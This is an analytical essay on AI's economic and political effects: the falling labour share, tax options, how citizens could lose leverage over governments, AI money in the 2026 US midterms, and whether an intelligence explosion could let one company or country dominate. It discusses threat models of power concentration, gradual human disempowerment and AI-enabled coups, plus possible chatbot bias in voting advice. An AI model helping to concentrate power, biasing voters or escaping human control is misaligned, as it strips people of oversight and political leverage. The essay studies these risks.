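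Owners also have to spend part of their income replacing equipment as it loses value. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose about 30% of their value each year. At that rate, a company that rents out $1 million of chips for $400,000 a year must set aside about $300,000 to replace them, which leaves $100,000 before its other costs. Labour-share figures usually compare pay with output before subtracting replacement costs, so they can overstate how much richer owners are getting.

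Taxes could redistribute whatever profit remains. In the r = 0.5 example, owners' income rises to 18.4, so a tax of just over 3% on it would raise as much as everyone earned in wages at the start. Governments would also have less reason to worry that taxes would discourage hard work.

Capital is hard to tax because it can move to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. At 100% a year, which might be possible when robots build robots, this takes a year or less. If workers are no longer necessary, factories also don't need to be near a skilled population. Taxing land and minerals avoids this problem but can't raise much, because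 they earn only a small part of total income.

In a later addition to the essay, Trammell and Patel also mention a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds paid out equally to everyone. In their model, this would discourage neither saving nor investment. But it would still allow ownership to concentrate completely. Everyone could have a comfortable income while a few people owned all the machines, so the tax would do little to prevent an oligarchy. Whether governments would still have to collect such taxes once they no longer needed people's work is a political question.

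### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the figures began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. By a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all American income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since those records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half.

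Most of this decline happened before AI could do much office work. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the labour share at 63.9% in early 2000, and Phillips shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least seven of the eleven points lost since 2000 were gone well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The economist Gregory Daco says in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI.

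The drop in labour's share of income since the pandemic is harder to explain. In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, Garga and Olivei (2026) find it across many industries. They attribute some of it to technology, which includes much more than AI. They find less evidence that firms have simply gained more power to raise prices, though new technology may have given them some of that power. Part of the drop could reverse. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, written for the New York Fed, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) compare it with earlier downturns. The early pattern looks more like the one after recessions before 2000, when labour's share recovered late in the expansion, than the one after the recessions of the 2000s, when it did not recover.

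Pay has meanwhile kept rising slowly. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay after inflation by 0.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers became slightly better off but received a smaller share of output, as in the r = 0.5 example. This is consistent with capital becoming a better replacement for labour, but weaker unions or a change in how businesses record their income could also explain it.

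AI can also hold wages down without replacing anyone. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centres are taking investment away from housing and manufacturing, which employ many more people for each dollar of capital. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. He also thinks a fall in labour's share of income strengthens oligarchy, because so much capital income goes to a small, extremely wealthy class.

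Employment figures give the pessimists less support. Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) reports that American unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

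Young graduates are a better test, since AI can do many entry-level tasks. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford working paper, caused alarm in August 2025 when it reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 with unemployment among graduates from previous summers, older graduates and young people without degrees, and found no significant increase. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

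The two findings can both be true. Young people shut out of one occupation may take worse jobs in another, which would not show up as unemployment. Employers may also stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as reduced hiring. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring and little firing, and regards the layoffs as merely delayed.

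Research assistants in economics are a useful test of whether AI replaces workers, because they clean data and write code, which AI does well. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used language models to read the acknowledgements in 11,718 working papers. The share thanking a human assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards, a small drop for a job so exposed to AI. But acknowledgements are an imperfect record of who was hired, and papers come out long after the work is done, so the newest models have had little time to affect the figures.

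Trammell and Patel agree with their critics that machines have complemented workers so far, so both sides would expect a job market roughly like today's, and these data can't settle their disagreement about full automation. The data do count against predictions that mass unemployment would have arrived by now. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects a lot of painful movement between jobs over years or decades but no lasting mass unemployment. He also says that people who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what all the extra output would be for.

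As long as some important work needs people, workers' share of income looks more likely to fall gradually than to collapse. But even a fall of one percentage point in the US would move about $330 billion a year from pay to profit, and more than half of that would go to the richest 1% if owners receive profits in proportion to their shares.

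## Would governments still need to answer to their citizens?

A tax on owners could in principle replace everyone's lost wages, but only if a government wanted to collect it and share out the proceeds. Most rich countries now spend heavily on schools, hospitals and pensions, and one explanation is that their governments have to, because they need the public's cooperation as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People have leverage because they can withhold that cooperation. If AI could do the work, bring in the revenue and protect the government, most people would have little left to withhold.

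### How people could lose their leverage

A government that closed a third of its secondary schools would save money immediately, but fifteen years later it would have fewer engineers and nurses to tax. If AI did the engineering and nursing, the government could close the schools without losing revenue. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies would stop investing in people for this reason. They compare this to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource and little on taxing their citizens' work.

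The argument also weakens the hope that parents' preference for human teachers would protect jobs, because, as Drago and Laine point out, someone needs a reason to fund the school. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. A government that depended on AI companies to a similar extent would have much less reason to care whether its people could earn a living.

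Governments need people's cooperation as well as their money. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because a state can't run without them. A tax office needs clerks, and most taxpayers pay without being forced. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. As each office replaces staff with AI to save money or keep up with rival countries, people lose these chances to refuse, although nobody has decided to abolish them. Elections could continue throughout. But ministers might rely on AI to suggest, draft and explain laws, and citizens might need AI to understand a law well enough to object to it.

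In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argues that owners of capital, skilled professionals and labourers have always needed one another. He thinks advanced economies built welfare states after industrialisation to head off socialist revolutions. If AI and robots ended this mutual dependence, the elite would gain by undoing reforms such as public education and would have no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. They might also withdraw socially into what he calls "isolated palace households".

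Carvalho also expects some leverage to pass from workers to AI companies. A general strike works because a country depends on its workers. If a country ran on AI, the companies supplying it could apply similar pressure by threatening to cut off service. They would also gain leverage over tax, because income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits. To fill the gap, the government would have to make a deal with the companies, which could ask for a say in how it spent the money, a form of political capture that requires neither a bribe nor a coup.

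These accounts differ on who ends up in charge. Carvalho's ends with an economic and political elite, so it comes closest to describing an oligarchy. Drago and Laine expect humans to keep control of states and companies for at least a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even the people at the top might eventually lose control. Drago and Laine are also much more confident in their account than Carvalho is in his. They describe what they expect to happen if nobody acts to prevent it, while Carvalho deliberately explores a tail risk, an outcome that may be unlikely but would be very bad.

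Carvalho points out that if anyone could run highly capable AI on their own computer, AI companies could no longer threaten to cut off people's access, but employers could still replace their workers. So breaking up the AI companies might restore competition without giving workers back their leverage.

This argument relies heavily on how useful people are, but usefulness alone has never been enough to give people power. Enslaved workers on American cotton plantations were extremely valuable to their owners, but the owners could force them to work, so they won almost no concessions. People have leverage when they are able to refuse. AI could therefore weaken their leverage by making refusal more dangerous as well as by making people less necessary. Surveillance could make refusal more dangerous well before machines could do most people's jobs.

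### When does revolt pay?

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a simple condition for when people would gain by revolting. Let θ be the share of income that goes to the rich and μ the fraction of the economy that a revolt would destroy. Without a revolt, everyone else gets 1 − θ. If they revolt, they take whatever survives, which is 1 − μ. They gain by revolting when 1 − μ > 1 − θ, or θ > μ.

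The table shows what people outside the elite would receive if total income were 100.

| Rich people's share (θ) | Fraction destroyed (μ) | Income without revolt | Income after revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 10 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

If a revolt would destroy only 30% of the economy, the rich would have to raise everyone else's income from 10 to 70 to prevent it, giving up 60 of their 90. A promise to do so might not be enough, because the rich can take the money back once the crowds go home. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why elites have sometimes extended the vote, which gives people a way to defend a concession after the danger to the elite has passed.

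If people receive 10 out of an economy of 100, a revolt that destroyed 95% of the economy would leave them with 5, so the rich would not have to concede anything to prevent it. Losses might be that high if, for example, the owners could disable the data centres and robots that produced nearly everything. A low chance of success also deters revolt. If rebels get nothing when they fail, a revolt that would destroy 30% of the economy and has a one-in-fourteen chance of succeeding is worth 70 / 14 = 5 to them on average.

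The bottom row shows that the elite could still take too much. If revolt would destroy 95% of the economy, the elite have to leave other people at least 5% of total income. In an economy forty times larger, that 5% would be twice what the whole economy produces now, so people could be much richer and still have very little power. But they would get the 5% only because revolt remained slightly dangerous. If AI made revolt hopeless, nothing in the model would stop their share from falling to zero, and they would have to rely on the elite's goodwill.

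One weakness of the model is that it treats everyone outside the elite as a single player. In practice, each person has to decide whether to risk prison without knowing who else will protest, and a government can exploit this by making people afraid to talk to one another. According to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), the Stasi, East Germany's political police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, for a population of about 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. AI could monitor every citizen at a fraction of the cost. Page also cites a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition technology.

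East Germany's government fell despite the Stasi. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces chose to let them pass rather than attack. Automated forces that reliably did what their controllers wanted would leave few such decisions to human beings. They would also help anyone trying to seize power by force, but even without a coup, a government could ignore people who cannot resist it.

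### Evidence from oil states

Oil gives a government money without much help from its citizens, so oil states offer a partial test of the leverage argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil governments taxed people lightly and bought their support, they spent more on security forces, and their people were slower to move into the educated, specialised work that tends to go with demands for a say in government.

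Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubted that oil causes authoritarianism. Oil-rich Saudi Arabia is not a democracy, but it wasn't one before it found oil either. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, to test whether a country became less democratic as its resource income grew than it otherwise would have. They found no general long-run harm to democracy, and many of their tests pointed to a benefit.

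Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that these long histories combine two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then took over their oil industries and received far more of the money. When Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies, but only after this change.

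That seems a plausible way to reconcile the results, and it suggests that AI's effect on governments would depend on who gets the profit. In the United States, the profit goes to companies and their shareholders, so the government's position resembles that of an oil state before nationalisation. It might have to bargain with companies richer and better informed than itself, much as Carvalho expects. A state that owned its AI industry would be closer to an oil state after nationalisation, with plenty of money and less need for taxpayers.

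Rulers of oil-rich countries have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

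Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most Gulf monarchies did. This fits the Acemoglu and Robinson model well, and it suggests that rich rulers of an automated economy would not be generous by default. Drago and Laine doubt that the same threat would work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot nearly all opposition early and defeat an armed uprising with cheap drones. They add that rulers who have bought off their people can always return to repression.

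The Gulf also suggests that people's power depends on more than their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up about a tenth of the population, and migrants do most of the work. The migrants are indispensable as a group but have almost no political leverage, because the state can deport any one of them and bring in a replacement. Citizens are much less necessary to production, yet the state treats them far better. Rulers might similarly go on looking after some people they did not need, such as their own nationals or co-religionists, while neglecting everyone else.

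Norway is a hopeful example because it has stayed democratic while getting about 30% of its state revenue from oil. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Long before it found oil, Norway had competent officials, a critical press and a democracy that had been stable since 1905. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. If AI profits affect governments as oil does, today's established democracies have a good chance of staying democratic, and the greater risk is that AI will keep existing dictators in power.

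But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs its people to run the hospitals, the army and the oil industry. Even Saudi Arabia needs human police. No oil state has ever managed without people. Norway's success therefore shows that good institutions can survive when citizens lose much of their leverage, but not that they could survive if citizens lost almost all of it.

### Why voters might keep their power

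People who lost their jobs to AI would still have the right to vote. If most people lived on benefits, they could elect a parliament that taxed the owners of AI, and the owners would have to pay, change the law or persuade officials to ignore it. This is a good reason to think mass unemployment would not lead straight to oligarchy. But voters would lose much of their protection if officials no longer depended on the public for anything besides votes. A minister who ignored an election result today would face strikes, unpaid taxes and mutinous soldiers, and these dangers help make officials obey the law.

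Pensioners show that people can have political influence without working. They don't serve in the army and many pay little income tax, but governments in rich countries spend heavily on them and are often afraid to cut their pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners are a less reassuring model for a whole population living on benefits. Workers accept the cost of pensions partly because they expect to claim one themselves and would otherwise have to support their parents. AI companies that paid for everyone's benefits would not have these reasons.

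Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects more generally that institutions don't simply do what the owners of capital want. Parliaments, courts and political parties have their own rules and loyalties, and they have often acted against the richest people. From 1951 to 1963, for example, the top rate of American income tax was at least 91%. But ordinary Americans had unusually good leverage then, because unions were strong and the country had recently depended on millions of conscripts, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

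Krier also sees danger in AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), which he co-wrote, builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a narrow corridor between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for its citizens to control. According to the summary in *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, AGI would probably push countries towards one extreme or the other, so countries would have to adapt their institutions to stay in the corridor. This is compatible with Drago and Laine's view, since they accept that culture and institutions change slowly and that economic incentives win out only in the long run. The disagreement is about how long institutions can resist those incentives.

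Citizens can use AI as well. Page imagines people having agents that instantly compare a politician's claims with the evidence and the politician's past statements. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched Operação Serenata de Amor, which uses software to search politicians' expenses for suspicious claims and publishes the results. In an experiment with around 3,000 people, using AI to investigate political questions made participants better at telling true information from false. Ordinary internet searches helped about as much, so AI mainly seems to make checking easier. That might still help people a lot if they would never have read through expense claims themselves.

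Page's hopeful scenario depends on the AI serving the citizen who uses it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some Americans used chatbots to research their ballots before the midterms. If a few companies supplied most of that advice, a slight bias towards their preferred candidates could affect many votes, and each voter would see only their own conversation. Even well-informed voters need a way to make a government act on what they know.

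AI progress might also stop before AI replaced most of the work people do for the state. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. The assumption does need defending, because if progress stopped after AI had taken over nearly all office work, human police, soldiers and technicians could still have a good deal of leverage. But AI has kept improving quickly through 2026, so it would be unwise to count on a halt.

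### The November 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections were the first big electoral test of AI money. Much of it went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

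The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

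Leading the Future picked three competitive races in the general election and lost them all, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, regards only South Carolina as competitive. Most of the network's general election money went to safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway. Such spending makes a campaign group's overall success rate misleading, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main group, advertised a rate of about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt.

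Those defeats could matter beyond the seats themselves, because a donor who can frighten a politician into changing a vote may never need to spend the money. White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear that the groups will spend against them, and Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's groups too.

Even so, the results are poor evidence that money from AI companies has no effect, because some of it went to groups that wanted tighter rules. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of the Public First network, which favours stronger safeguards. The groups wanting tighter rules did better, but by her figures they also spent more on the elections, $44.4 million against $27.9 million for groups wanting lighter rules, and a good part of their money came from Anthropic.

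Money did not reliably buy victory for either side. In June, the industry's network, Leading the Future, spent more than $8.1 million in a New York Democratic primary against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he still lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The candidates' parties seem to have mattered more than their donors. Among the candidates Gage lists, Public First backed four Democrats who won, four Republicans who lost, and one Republican who won. The donors and their aims were the same for both parties' candidates. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were in trouble whatever they thought about AI.

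The same problem affects a figure in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Of the 15 House Republicans it had counted as defeated, 13 were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. That would be good evidence of a backlash only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. They may not have been, since Republicans in general leaned towards supporting data centres.

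Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. These views are compatible, because someone can worry a lot about AI and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI also added to other concerns, including the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy.

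The elections, like the ballot measures on data centres, are evidence against the claim that AI companies have already captured American politics. Voters removed politicians whom rich donors had supported, and the losers are leaving office. It is less clear whether the new Congress can restrain the companies. Hashim thinks a strong law on frontier AI is now much more likely. But if Democrats have 56 senators, they will need four Republican votes to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and then President Trump's signature. Irwin and colleagues expect voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians managed to do anything.

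None of this tests what would happen once governments no longer needed their people. In November 2026, the American government still relied on human taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so the leverage argument implies that voters should have had plenty of power. An election in a country that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be a much better test, but if voters lost their power there, they would struggle to win it back.

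## Could one company or country pull far enough ahead to dominate?

Competition gives governments some protection against AI companies, because a government could switch to another company if one threatened to cut off its service. That protection would disappear if one company or country got so far ahead that nobody else could compete. The leading developers are only months apart now, but that gap could matter much more if AI began to improve itself.

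### Why a small lead might grow

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays fixed. For example, if both grow at 3% a year, one that starts 20% larger will stay 20% larger.

Growth could also speed up as an economy gets bigger. A larger economy can build more robots and run more AI researchers, which make it grow faster still. A simple formula for this is:

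Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − Y0·t)

Y0 is the starting size and t is time. The growth rate in this formula equals the current size, so an economy of size 5 grows at five times the percentage rate of an economy of size 1. The table shows a leader that starts at 1.2 and a follower that starts at 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.25 |
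| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The follower reaches every size exactly one-sixth of a time unit after the leader did. But the leader grows more and more during that lag, so the ratio of their sizes rises from 1.2 to 6. People usually measure AI leads in months, and a lead that stays the same in months can still be growing fast in size.

The formula makes the leader infinitely large shortly after t = 0.8, so it can only describe growth until something limits the leader. Once the leader reaches that limit, the follower starts to catch up, which means even an enormous lead could be temporary.

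### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so capability grows faster and faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base their version of the argument on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI does grows more than 500 times as fast. They estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was rising 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms made each unit of computation three times as effective, and that improvements after training added another factor of three. Together, these are equivalent to more than thirtyfold growth in computation a year. This growth hardly affects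 the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI does about as much as people, the total starts to grow at AI's pace. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history ran ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Rivals and regulators would have equally little time to react to a company pulling ahead.

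The argument is weaker if something other than thinking limits research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the easiest ideas run out first. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, the rate at which algorithms improve grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so making researchers nine times faster makes algorithms improve only three times faster. Overall progress speeds up even less, because it also depends on how much computation goes into training. Similarly, an earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* is that making engineers 1.6 times faster sped up overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

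An intelligence explosion requires AI's contribution to AI research to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder. If that happens, whoever has the most chips will probably lead, since more chips let them run more AI researchers and more experiments.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by outgrowing every other economy. Tom Davidson explores this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which increases its output further. If that makes growth accelerate, the largest economy could end up with more than 99% of world output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

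Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead, because several smaller countries can combine into a larger economy than the leader's. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

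No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent ASML's chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson thinks a country might accept this setback if its economy were growing fast enough to recover within weeks, or that it might cut trade ties gradually.

He has more trouble with the objection that other countries could copy the leader. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. A country that sells access to its AI lets buyers train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories are also outside the United States. An American AI would probably earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany.

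To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson can imagine an alliance of democracies doing this to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group doing it after a coup. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it.

A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that secrets would leak much less once AI did the research, because few or no humans would know anything worth stealing and spies could not get jobs in a company staffed by AI. This is convincing for training methods but less so for products, which customers can study for as long as they like.

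A single company would coordinate more easily than a country, but it would start with far less. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of capital. Davidson estimates that capital would take about a year to double soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month instead, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson now considers doubling times shorter than a year more plausible if an intelligence explosion comes first, but he still thinks the company would probably fail, partly because its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

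Davidson also suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. This depends on rivals letting the leader take those resources.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

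METR relied in part on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It roughly guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

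The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further progress. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Its reason for the redactions is understandable, but it creates a serious problem, because information that would show whether a company is pulling away would often also help its rivals catch up.

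The redactions also matter because Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

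Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks researchers must now be working about ten times faster to double the overall pace, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. She points out that if this kept compounding, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost all cognitive tasks) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

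A single doubling in pace does not prove that an explosion has begun, because progress could then hold steady at the higher rate, which would still be exponential growth. Cotra's best reply is that staying at the higher rate already requires AI to help more and more, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. But according to METR, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers saw only early signs that it might soon.

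Faster progress at Anthropic does not necessarily mean that it is pulling ahead of its rivals. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4, though the drop might reflect differences in how well the tests suit each company's models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on the original index and that Google was closer to them than at any time since February. This comparison used released models, so a company could have had a larger lead internally.

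Revenue is a stronger hint that one company is pulling ahead. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. This growth looks faster than exponential because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, became a larger part of the total. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's each year, and it could spend that revenue on chips. However, few companies can grow tenfold a year for long, because they run out of customers.

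### How quickly others catch up

An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days later these models reached the same scores as closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's was 177.

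Other estimates of the lag are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts American developers six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The lag probably varies by skill, and a follower can catch up on familiar tests before it does on new kinds of work.

Countries differ much more in computing power than in the quality of their models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could release, and therefore how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that Horinger's computing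 power was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of that range.

The United States also leads China in total computing power, by about seven to one according to Wang and nine to one according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a ninefold lead equals a little under two years of growth. China cannot easily close the gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think export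 controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

More computing power speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research only 1.9 times as fast. But computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Even if China matched the best American model tomorrow, the United States could still put about nine times as many AI workers into its companies and armed forces as China could.

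Some of China's progress depends on American work. Davidson points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 model by copying American companies' training techniques and improving on them. A developer can also use distillation, in which it asks a rival's stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers.

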